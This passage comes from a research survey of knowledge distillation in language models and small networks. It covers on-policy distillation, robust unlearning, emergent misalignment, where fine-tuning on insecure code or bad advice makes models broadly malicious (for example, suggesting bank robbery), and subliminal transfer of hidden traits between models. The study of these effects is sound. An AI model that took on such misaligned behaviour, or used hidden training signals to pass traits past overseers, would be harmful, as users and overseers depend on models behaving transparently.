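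Lu and Liu argue that knowledge transfer is the better explanation. They sorted tokens by whether the baseline student and the teacher each ranked the correct token in their top ten. The distilled student's perplexity was 30% to 40% lower than the baseline's where only the teacher did, and 55% to 65% higher where only the baseline did. Copying the teacher would produce this pattern, but the sorting exaggerates it. If the baseline fails on a token partly by bad luck, almost any retrained student will tend to do better there, and worse where the baseline was lucky.

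They also calculate that label smoothing should help most on easy tokens, whereas distillation helped most on hard ones. They didn't train a student with label smoothing, which would have tested this directly.

They did measure fidelity in a smaller set of students. Even with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, which improved their predictions, the students' ten most likely tokens overlapped slightly less with the teacher's than with those of the baseline student, which was trained without a teacher.

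### The assumption that other abilities survive

Developers often judge a student by a headline score, such as accuracy on one benchmark. Wang gives the name "retention assumption" to the inference behind this practice:

$$m(S) \approx m(T) \;\Rightarrow\; c(S) \approx c(T)$$

Here $m$ is the headline score, $S$ and $T$ are the student and teacher, and $c$ is any other ability that matters in use, such as robustness, knowing when to decline a question, or calibration. Calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The inference fails because two models with the same score can behave differently.

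Wang collects cases where such differences appeared. In one study of code models, distilled students kept their ordinary accuracy, but their performance under adversarial attack fell by up to 285% more than their teachers' did. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Dark Knowledge* that calibration in image classifiers passes from teacher to student independently of accuracy.

Distillation can improve a student's overall score while introducing a new fault. Ojha and colleagues trained a face classifier without a teacher, and it was about equally accurate across racial groups. They then trained the same design by distillation from a teacher that was more accurate overall but relatively poor on one group. The distilled student was more accurate overall than the first classifier, but it gained less on that group and so was less fair.

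Wang accepts that some abilities aren't worth keeping and that some teacher behaviours are better lost. The evidence is a collection of separate cases, so it doesn't show how often a student with a good headline score has lost something important.

### Prefixes that the student writes

Every language-model student produces unseen inputs as it writes, even when the prompt was in the distillation set. In ordinary distillation, it learns to predict each token after a prefix that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) points out that this text can contain mistakes that never appeared in the teacher's text.

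Suppose the student has a 1% chance of leaving the familiar prefixes at each token it writes, and never returns once it has left. The chance that it has left by token $n$ is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is about 10% by token 10, 63% by token 100 and over 99% by token 500.

Imitation learning, the study of systems that learn by copying a demonstrator, has a standard bound on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the student's average chance per token of departing from the teacher's choice, measured on new prefixes that the teacher wrote, and let each token add a loss between 0 and 1. Until its first departure, the student has lost nothing relative to the teacher. In a text of $T$ tokens, the chance that it has departed by any given point is at most $T\epsilon$. In the worst case it loses 1 on every token from then on, and adding this up over all $T$ tokens gives

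$$\text{expected extra loss} \le T^2\epsilon$$

The bound grows with the square of the length because a longer text has more places to make a mistake and more tokens after each mistake to spoil. With a constant 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 tokens, the worst case is about 37 spoiled tokens on average, compared with one if each mistake affected only its own token.

The bound assumes that a student never recovers once it departs from the teacher's text, so it's pessimistic for language models. A student that writes "big" where its teacher would have written "large" will usually continue sensibly, because its pretraining included plenty of similar text.

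### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own prefixes. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer. The teacher then reads this answer and, at each position, gives its probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at those positions. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. The usual loss is

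$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_s(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^s(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\,\|\,p^t(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the answer that the student wrote. Each update treats the answers as fixed and changes only the student's probabilities along them.

The KL divergence here is the reverse of the one in ordinary distillation, because the student's distribution comes first. Reverse KL mainly penalises tokens to which the student gives a high probability and the teacher a low one. It does little to raise the probability of a token that the student almost never produces. If the teacher gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 and the student gives them 0.001 and 0.999, training with either divergence raises the rare token's score. But the gradient on that score has a magnitude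 of 0.499 with forward KL and about 0.007 with reverse KL, some 70 times smaller.

A version that needs less compute uses only the tokens that the student generated. According to *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), this is the most common implementation. The reward for each token is $\log p^t(y_n) - \log p^s(y_n)$, so training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did. For example, if the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.4, the reward is +0.69. If those probabilities are 0.05 and 0.5, the reward is −2.3.

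Training on the student's own prefixes can also improve the error bound. Let $\epsilon$ now be the rate of departures on those prefixes, and let $u$ be the largest extra loss a single departure could cause if the teacher wrote the rest of the text. The expected extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$. If the teacher can always recover from a mistake, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. If it can't, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. The student's text may also be unfamiliar to the teacher, so *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers must check how reliably the teacher scores it.

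### Measured gains from on-policy training

Most comparisons of on-policy and ordinary distillation change several things at once. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separately varied who writes the training text, the direction of the KL divergence, and the learning rate. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter ones on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions.

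On new questions of the same kind, the best average accuracy was 72% after training on on-policy text and 73% after training on the teacher's text. The teacher's answers were about 100 tokens long, and the similar accuracies suggest that compounding errors do little harm at that length. In a test on mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL did best, as the theory would suggest, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting only once.

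Training on the student's own (on-policy) text had a clearer advantage on harder problems. Among students trained on arithmetic puzzles with three numbers and tested on puzzles with four, those trained on their own text scored 10% to 15% higher than those trained on the teacher's, with either form of KL. *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that rank search results, where the on-policy advantage was smallest on familiar data and larger on shifted data.

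The distillation procedure can also determine whether a visible habit transfers. Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained on the teacher's text began to answer almost entirely in Spanish, and so did on-policy students trained with forward KL. On-policy students trained with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English. This is probably because the teacher still assigned quite a high probability to English when the answer so far was in English, and reverse KL didn't push the student towards Spanish words the student never wrote.

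The learning rate, which is part of the student's prior, was the main factor in how much of its earlier ability the student kept in other domains. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one, regardless of who wrote the text. With forward KL, accuracy on the trained tasks was about the same at both rates.

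### Prompts from other domains

On-policy distillation can change a student's behaviour in domains where it had no training prompts. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student that trained only on mathematics improved from 38.9 to 54.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 26.3 to 25.9, a change too small to mean much.

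In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics prompts with one of two teachers. A teacher that was good at science raised the student's GPQA-Diamond score well above its starting level, while a teacher that was worse at science than the student lowered the score. The teacher therefore determined the direction of the change on science questions, although neither student saw any in training.

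The student seems to learn a general way of reasoning, since mathematics problems that the teacher never solved were as useful for training as those it always solved. This reasoning transferred strongly to other domains mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, so transfer also depends on the student's starting weights.

This makes specialist teachers difficult to combine. Li and colleagues assigned mathematics prompts to one teacher, and science and instruction-following prompts to another. As they increased the mathematics teacher's share of the prompts, the student's scores on science, programming and instruction-following fell towards that teacher's lower scores.

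Transfer can also decline with further training. *DemoPSD* (2026) reports that under SDPO, a form of self-distillation, accuracy on unfamiliar chemistry questions reached 40.5% early in training and then fell to 28.6%. The proposed explanation is that the model matched its teacher too closely on the training questions and stopped exploring other ways to answer.

Transfer to shifted domains is a side effect, because the teacher scores only answers to the training prompts. On-policy training directly covers the prefixes the student tends to write for those prompts, including its common mistakes. It doesn't cover other kinds of prompts or prefixes the student rarely writes. If the student writes a kind of prefix once in a million answers, and training uses 100,000 answers, the teacher has about a 90% chance of never scoring one.

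## What the student's starting weights contribute

When a student trained on mathematics prompts, the effect on other domains was strong mainly if the student and teacher came from the same base model. Starting weights can also matter without such a match. In the linear case, the part of the student's weights outside the span of the distillation data keeps its starting value, and a pretrained language model starts with far more learned structure than a random network. Researchers can measure this contribution by keeping the teacher and distillation set fixed and changing the student's starting weights, which reverses the control-teacher test.

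### Matching outputs from different starts

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with language models of 100 million parameters. The teacher had been trained on a billion tokens of English and no Korean. One student had already been trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, while the other started with random weights. Both students had the same architecture as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities on an equal mix of English and Korean text.

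The teacher predicted Korean text like a model that doesn't know the language, so the bilingual student had to learn to predict it equally badly. The distillation loss fell close to zero for both students, so their outputs on such text were nearly identical.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and compared the best score at each point in training. The student that had previously learned Korean relearned it rapidly. The randomly initialized student learned it about as slowly as the teacher. The pattern was the same at every learning rate.

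The arithmetic version used models with 300 million parameters. The teacher was trained on English text and addition and subtraction problems. The experienced student had also been trained on multiplication and division, while the other student started from random weights. After both students had matched the teacher, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on multiplication and division. The experienced student again recovered the skill much faster than the randomly initialised one.

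Two models with the same outputs can respond differently to training, as the linear example showed with a student that multiplied one feature by 3. Another example suggests why a suppressed skill comes back so fast. Suppose the right output is 1. One student still computes this answer but multiplies it by a weight $a$, which is now 0. Another computes its output as the product $a\,b$ of two weights, both at 0.01. Their outputs are 0 and 0.0001. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.5, five gradient steps bring the first student to 0.97 and the second only to 0.006. The second needs 13 steps to reach 0.97, because the gradient on each of its weights is proportional to the other weight, and both start small.

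The Korean experiment provides limited evidence about unseen inputs because Korean text was in the distillation set. Both students learned the teacher's behaviour on it, and the difference between them appeared only after further training. The experiment therefore shows what the weights store, but not how a student without that further training answers an input that distillation never covered. A direct test would distil the bilingual student on English alone and then measure its predictions on Korean. By analogy with the linear case, the student would probably keep some of its Korean, but how much would depend on how far the two languages share features inside the network.

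### Distilling a suppressed model

The same difference is useful to developers who want to remove a dangerous ability. Unlearning methods fine-tune a model until it stops showing the ability, but a little more fine-tuning often brings the ability back. Lee and colleagues applied three such methods, then used each resulting model to teach a randomly initialised student with the same architecture.

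One method trains the model to give every token the same probability on unwanted text, while keeping its loss on wanted text low. In the bilingual model, this raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss of a uniform guess over a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In the arithmetic model, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 1.3% on multiplication and division, and from 87.5% to 79.5% on addition and subtraction.

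The suppressed models relearned the ability quickly, but their students relearned it far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on data without the unwanted material. A randomly initialised student has only its teacher's outputs to learn from, and these no longer showed the ability.

In arithmetic, the benefit was smaller when the teacher had been trained with a method that disrupts a model's internal activations on unwanted text. That teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, so its outputs may have taught the student part of the skill. Lee and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to this teacher's poorer balance between the abilities it kept and those it lost.

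### A dial between old weights and a fresh start

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried starting it from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a fresh random initialisation and $\beta$ sets its scale. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ acts as a dial. At 0, the student inherits the suppressed model's weights unchanged. At 1, none of the old weights remain, and if $\beta$ is also 1, the student is an ordinary random network. The main experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, so at $\alpha = 0.6$ the student started with the old weights at 40% of their size, plus noise at 6% of its usual scale. (In the ResNet experiments, a similar mix moved the student closer to its teacher's weights.)

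Distillation then repaired the damage. It continued until the student recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted material, or had trained once on the whole pretraining set. To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues compared performance $P$ on the unwanted material after relearning:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}$$

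A score of 0 means the student relearned the ability as well as the suppressed model did. A score of 1 means it did no better than a model trained on filtered data, which had never had the ability.

Raising $\alpha$ made students more robust, but repairing them took more compute. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute, and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already had a noticeable effect. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of about 0.55. At the strongest setting, students were as robust as a model trained on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. Changing $\beta$ mattered much less, and shrinking the old weights without adding noise could also work.

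The old weights also hold abilities that the developer wants to keep. Gemma-2-2B, a public model, had trained on 2 trillion tokens, but Lee and colleagues distilled on only 300 million. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge across many subjects, the original model scored 55%. The retrained models scored 49% at $\alpha = 0.25$, 37% at 0.35 and 25% at 0.6, which is no better than guessing.

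These scores are more direct evidence about unseen inputs than the Korean results. The distillation set was mostly web pages, encyclopedia articles and chats, and the student got no training on the exam's subjects between distillation and the exam. With so little distillation, most of the student's knowledge had to come from its starting weights. But the scores don't isolate that contribution, because a badly damaged student probably also matches its teacher less closely on the distillation set.

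### Emergent misalignment

Starting weights also affect how a student generalises from the answers it copies. A pretrained language model has learned which kinds of text tend to occur together, so training on one kind can make related kinds more likely. For example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer 6,000 Python requests with code that had security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

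*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises controls that tie emergent misalignment to the meaning of the answers. Neither fine-tuning on secure code nor fine-tuning on insecure code with an educational framing caused it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each subject, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on one type of answer at a time and tested it on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned behaviour. Both types of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, but correct answers did not. One model fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

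In datasets that mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were incorrect, but for code it took 75%. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the misalignment can't simply be due to the loss of that training.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to personas, or characters, that the model learned from its pretraining text. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many features, to find the features that fine-tuning had strengthened. One of these features responds most strongly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

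On this account, bad advice is something a malicious or sarcastic character would write. Strengthening that character makes the bad advice in the training data more likely, which lowers the loss, but it also brings out the character's other habits. The student learns the wrong answers from the training data, but the link from bad car advice to bank robbery comes from its pretraining.

### Which unseen inputs change

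If the starting model's associations drive the effect, its activations before fine-tuning should help predict which answers will change. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 822 prompts from real conversations, measuring how far the original model's activations for each prompt lay from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. The closer they were to that average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

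These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever network layer gave the best result, so distance will predict the answer to a single prompt less well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted scores for individual questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation.

Li and colleagues regard their results as evidence against the persona account. When they instructed the original models to act evil, the correlation with distance averaged −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across models. They also found that models fine-tuned on different data don't always share an internal direction for misalignment. In one base model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code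 had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model even raised its rate of misaligned answers, from 4.5% to 15.3%.

The two accounts may still be compatible. An instruction to act evil applies to every prompt, but fine-tuning could strengthen a character mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets strengthened different mixes of features, and that insecure code produced the most unusual mix.

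Where misalignment spreads seems to depend more on the task in the training data than on its subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one of 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical tutoring or sports summaries. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject.

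Another experiment varied the starting weights directly, using small models and artificial data. Each task had two valid answer rules, one of which was labelled misaligned. The models were pretrained on data containing different shares of that rule, then trained to follow the aligned rule, and finally fine-tuned on the misaligned rule in one domain. As the misaligned rule's share of the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%, misalignment in other domains rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task. On the easiest task, misalignment in other domains stayed between 15% and 18%.

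In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining at a larger scale. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their pretraining text contained about AI, then gave them identical post-training. They tested the models on several thousand scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for a model whose pretraining text included about 1% synthetic documents describing well-behaved AI systems.

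Those documents covered the same scenarios as the test questions, so the rate would be higher than 9% on new scenarios. But before post-training, the documents also lowered the rate on questions they didn't cover, from 40% to 6%.

The rest of the fine-tuning data also matters. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT on three sets of harmful advice. Only Qwen trained on risky financial advice became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. The researchers attribute the weak effect in the other cases to ordinary chat data in the training mix. Such data gives the model direct examples of how to answer everyday questions, so it extrapolates less from the harmful ones.

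### Whether a hidden signal is also at work

Anyone who reads the training answers can see that they are bad, and a model with ordinary associations can extend that badness to other topics, so none of this requires a hidden teacher signal. The educational control supports this reading. The code was still insecure, but the framing gave an innocent reason for it, and the effect disappeared. A signal hidden in the code should have survived the new framing, unless the framing also changed how the student responded to the signal.

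A hidden signal could still add to the effect. In the main experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o both wrote the wrong answers and learned from them, and subliminal learning is most likely when teacher and student share starting weights. Their reinforcement-learning experiments largely avoid this problem, because the reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers and a grader gave higher scores to wrong ones. The model still became misaligned, although it had no teacher's text or probabilities to copy.

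To avoid subliminal learning, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The answers readers rated worst caused broad misalignment, and the best-rated answers to the same questions did too, to a lesser degree. The poor quality of the answers therefore explains only part of the effect. Fine-tuning may have caused some of the rest by weakening the models' earlier safety training.

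Wang and colleagues found less than 1% misalignment after fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written data, including insecure code and wrong mathematics, as long as the model stayed coherent. This could mean that model-written answers carry something beyond their visible content, but the visible content also differs, because human errors tend to be less consistent than errors a model makes on request.

A rewriting test could help settle the question. A person or an unrelated model would reword every harmful answer while keeping its advice, tone and format. If the effect stayed just as strong, a signal in the original wording could not be the cause. A weaker effect would be harder to interpret, because rewording can also change visible features. When Li and colleagues put the same content into an advice format and a code format, the code version caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. This difference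 doesn't point to a hidden signal, because their test questions were ordinary chat questions, which are more like the advice format.

A control-teacher test would compare a malicious teacher with a harmless one instructed to write equally bad answers. Readers should be unable to tell the two sets of answers apart. If only visible content matters, both groups of students should be equally misaligned on unseen questions. The two teachers should also have equal effects when both write correct answers.

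Askin and colleagues found that when students learned from a teacher's full probabilities, those probabilities had far more influence than the text. They kept the prompts fixed and varied which model wrote the responses and which model, the teacher, supplied the probabilities. When the teacher was a model misaligned on medical tutoring, its students gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time if it had also written the responses, and 51.7% if a model misaligned on sports summaries had written them. With the sports model as teacher, the rates were 12.8% on the medical model's responses and 16.4% on its own. In ordinary emergent misalignment experiments, the student is trained only on text, so a control would have to change the source of the answers but keep their visible content the same.

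## Hidden teacher signal in small networks

A language model's text carries both its visible content and any hidden signal, so the two are hard to separate. With a small image classifier, researchers can train the student on targets that have no visible content. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported subliminal learning in 2025, did this alongside their work on language models.

### Learning digits from noise

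The network classifies MNIST digits. It has ten class outputs, one per digit, and a few extra outputs that stand for nothing. Both kinds are weighted sums of the same last hidden layer. The experiment has four steps:

1. Teacher and student receive the same random starting weights.
2. The teacher trains on labelled digits, using only its class outputs. The weights of the extra outputs stay as they were, but the extra outputs still change because the hidden layers beneath them do.
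3. The student trains on images of random noise to match the teacher's extra outputs. It gets no digits, labels or class outputs.
4. The student classifies real test digits with its class outputs, whose own weights have had no training.

With three extra outputs, Cloud and colleagues' student classified more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Kitkana and Arora repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Accuracy averaged 55.3% but ranged from 26% to 76% across runs.

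In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li and colleagues used 20 extra outputs and added a control teacher that was about as good at digits as the original teacher but had started from different weights. The original teacher's student reached 75.2%, while the control teacher's student scored 9.5%. So neither training on noise nor copying a competent digit classifier is enough to produce the effect.

The skill reaches the student through its hidden layers. When Li and colleagues trained only those layers, accuracy was still 73.1%, but when they trained only the weights of the extra outputs, it stayed at 8.4%. Noise worked better than real digits as the distillation set, and a single constant image was among the worst inputs. They attribute the advantage of noise to its exercising more of the network than digits do, since digits all have a similar structure.

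The student also needs more than a constant shift in its hidden layers to learn the digits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes subliminal learning in language models to a steering vector, a direction added to the model's activations. Training only the digit network's biases, which add a constant to each unit, left the student's accuracy close to 10%, so the paper does not explain the effect in small networks.

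### One step from shared starting weights

A short derivation shows why matching meaningless outputs can teach anything. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + v$ the teacher's weights after a small change $v$. Let $h(\theta)$ list every output that the student has to match, on every distillation input. The Jacobian $J$ records how much each of these outputs changes, at $\theta_0$, per unit change in each weight. For small $v$,

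$$h(\theta_0 + v) \approx h(\theta_0) + Jv$$

If the loss is half the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs, its gradient at $\theta_0$ is $-J^\top J v$. With learning rate $\eta$, the student's first step is therefore

$$s = \eta\, J^\top J v$$

and its inner product with the teacher's change is

$$s \cdot v = \eta\, v^\top J^\top J v = \eta\,\|Jv\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The squared length is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on any output in the list. Otherwise, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher in weight space.

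Suppose the teacher's change was one small gradient step on the digit loss. Then $v$ points in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. The student's step has a non-negative inner product with $v$, so to first order it can't raise the digit loss, even though the student has never seen a digit.

This doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular input. For example, suppose a teacher and student each have two weights that start at $(0,0)$, and the teacher has moved to $(1,2)$. The only distillation output equals the first weight. With $\eta = 0.5$, the student moves to $(0.5, 0)$, and its distance from the teacher falls from 2.24 to 2.06. On an unseen input whose output is the second weight minus the first, both networks started at 0. The teacher now gives 1 and the student gives −0.5, so distillation has moved the student further from the teacher's answer even though their weights are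 closer. The guarantee applies to a particular input only in an artificial case that Li and colleagues analyse, where the teacher took one training step on that input alone.

How much the student can learn depends on how much of $v$ affects the distillation outputs. If $J$ stayed fixed, many small steps would take the student to the projection of $v$ onto the directions that affect those outputs, as in the linear case. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) computed this projection for a digit network with 128 hidden units and six extra outputs. The student had 614,400 numbers to match across 102,400 noise images, but only about 102,500 weights.

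The projection was about 97% as long as the teacher's full weight change and kept about 93% of its first-order effect on digit classification. Although digits look nothing like noise, the weight changes that matter for classifying them lie almost entirely within the span of those detectable from the noise inputs.

### What happens over many steps

The derivation covers only the first step. After it, the student has new weights and a new Jacobian, and nothing ensures that later steps also help with digits. Kitkana and Arora checked this by comparing each actual training step with the step that would have lowered the digit loss fastest. The two had a positive inner product on 78% of steps, but the alignment was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075.

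To test whether such a weak alignment could matter, they removed it. Whenever a step would have lowered the digit loss to first order, they subtracted the part of the step that would have lowered it. Average accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as quickly as before.

A student can therefore match the teacher equally well on the noise used for distillation whether or not it learns to classify digits. Ordinary gradient descent from the shared weights happens to produce a student that can classify them. Kitkana and Arora also tried a milder intervention, a penalty that held the extra outputs near their starting values early in training and then faded. It slowed the learning of digits, but final accuracy was still 49.0%.

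Li and colleagues explain the persistence by splitting the effect of each later step into a part that always helps and two disturbances, one from changes in the Jacobian and one from the teacher's training on other images. They argue that the disturbances average out while the helpful part accumulates. This is plausible as long as the weights don't move far.

The effect disappears if the teacher moves too far from the starting point it shares with the student. Chauhan and Shah (*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, 2026) varied the teacher's learning rate but kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so a higher rate generally moved the teacher further from that point. Their students had three extra outputs to match.

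| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 75.5% | 43.2% |
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

In the last row, the teacher still classifies digits very well, but its student does no better than chance. Zhang and Chen found a similar rise and fall. At first, a larger change to the teacher's weights gives the student a clearer signal. Beyond some distance, they argue, many different weight changes can produce similar outputs, so a student can match the outputs without its weights moving closer to the teacher's.

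### Which weights have to match

The one-step result assumes that all the starting weights are shared. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) show that the effect does not require all of them to be shared. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 units and, in the standard set-up, ten extra outputs. Before distillation, they gave one part of the student new random weights and left the rest unchanged.

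New weights in the first hidden layer, the second or both made learning less efficient, but the student still learned to classify digits when it matched enough extra outputs. New weights for the extra outputs strongly suppressed this learning. With new weights for the class outputs, accuracy stayed at chance however many extra outputs the student matched.

The output layers matter because they connect the two networks' features. Each extra output is a weighted sum of the 256 features in the last hidden layer. If the student uses the same weights for these sums as the teacher and matches the teacher's outputs on enough noise, its features have to become more like the teacher's, whatever its hidden layers' initial weights. The student can then classify digits from those features with its untrained class weights, because the teacher's class weights usually keep roughly their original directions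 during training.

Ten sums reveal only a small part of 256 features. In their most favourable set-up, Brockers and colleagues used 500 extra outputs and five million noise images, and froze the teacher's class weights and the student's extra-output weights. The student, whose hidden layers started from new random weights, reached 96.8% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for its teacher. Since 500 different sums are generally enough to determine 256 features, this set-up is close to ordinary distillation with the teacher's features as the targets.

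This also explains the failed control in the experiment by Li and colleagues. They call shared starting weights a strict requirement, but their control teacher started with different weights in every layer, including the output layers.

#### New weights in the output layers

Brockers and colleagues prove that a student with random class weights can't beat guessing on average. Under the usual ways of drawing random weights, any reordering of the ten class outputs is equally likely, so the output for "3" is as likely to respond to 7s as to 3s, whatever features the student has learned. A single student can still score above 20% by chance. A student with chance accuracy may still have learned features that separate the digits well, because its random class weights can give those digits the wrong labels.

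A mismatch in the extra outputs does less harm, because their weights train along with the rest of the student. If the hidden layers start out the same as the teacher's, training can turn mismatched extra-output weights partly back towards the teacher's. Chauhan and Shah saw substantial recovery with three extra outputs. Accuracy fell from 64.3% to 38.0% when only those outputs had new weights, and to 9.3% when the whole output layer did. According to Brockers and colleagues, no such recovery is possible if the hidden layers are random too.

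#### Different architectures and amounts of data

A student can also learn from a teacher with a different architecture. Brockers and colleagues gave students one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or replaced the hidden layers with a convolutional network of about the same size. These students shared only the two output layers with the teacher but still did better than chance. The convolutional student learned more from smoothly varying noise than from independent random pixels, which barely activate its filters. Very narrow students couldn't reproduce the teacher's features, while very wide ones fitted the noise without learning anything that carried over to new inputs.

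More noise images can partly make up for having few extra outputs. With fully shared starting weights and just one extra output, accuracy reached about 83% when the student saw enough noise, then declined as more was added. A single number per image provides little information about the teacher, but that information accumulates over many images. Extra outputs compensated poorly for having few noise images. With only 1,000 noise images per pass through the data, accuracy levelled off at about 29% even with thousands of extra outputs.

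Even a student that shares every starting weight with its teacher can fail to learn the task well. When the last hidden layer had thousands of units, the student's accuracy collapsed although the teacher's didn't. At that width, noise in the gradients turns the output weights away from their starting directions. Freezing the student's extra-output weights prevented much of the drop in accuracy. Harder tasks also transferred less well. On sets of handwritten characters with up to 47 classes, student accuracy fell much faster than teacher accuracy as the number of classes grew.

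### Aligned representations and subspaces

Chauhan and Shah describe the same effect in terms of representations, the patterns of activity in a network's hidden layers. On their account, a shared output layer gives both networks a common coordinate system, and training changes the student's first layer until the student's representations line up with the teacher's. Freezing the student's first layer lowered accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing its output layer lowered it only to 38.2%. This agrees with Brockers and colleagues, because an output layer can be essential even if it doesn't need to change during training.

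Another experiment tested whether the amount of information in the extra outputs could explain the results. It trained a student on the average of the extra outputs from several teachers, each of which had started from different weights. On test digits, the averaged outputs carried about as much information about the digit as a single teacher's, roughly 1.8 bits out of a possible 3.3. But student accuracy fell from 64.3% with one teacher to 34.8% with two and 19.8% with five. Informative targets are therefore not enough if the student can't use the information. Part of the drop may have a simpler cause, since averaging dilutes the outputs of the one teacher that shares the student's starting weights with outputs from teachers that don't.

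Their main measure of alignment is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two networks represent the same inputs, with a maximum of 1. As they moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's in 16 stages, CKA and student accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. Moving the starting weights apart could lower both, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

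A further reason for caution is that a CKA of 0.89 can accompany either substantial transfer or none. In the learning-rate experiment, accuracy fell to chance while CKA fell only from 0.96 to 0.89. In the 16-stage experiment, accuracy was only halfway through its fall at a CKA of about 0.85.

One possible reason is that overall similarity misses the few directions that matter. Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025) argued this in *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models*, using BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and artificial sentences. The teacher learned a public label (whether two words in the sentence matched) and an unrelated private label. Students copied only the public outputs. The researchers then used a linear classifier to try to read the private label from each student's internal activity.

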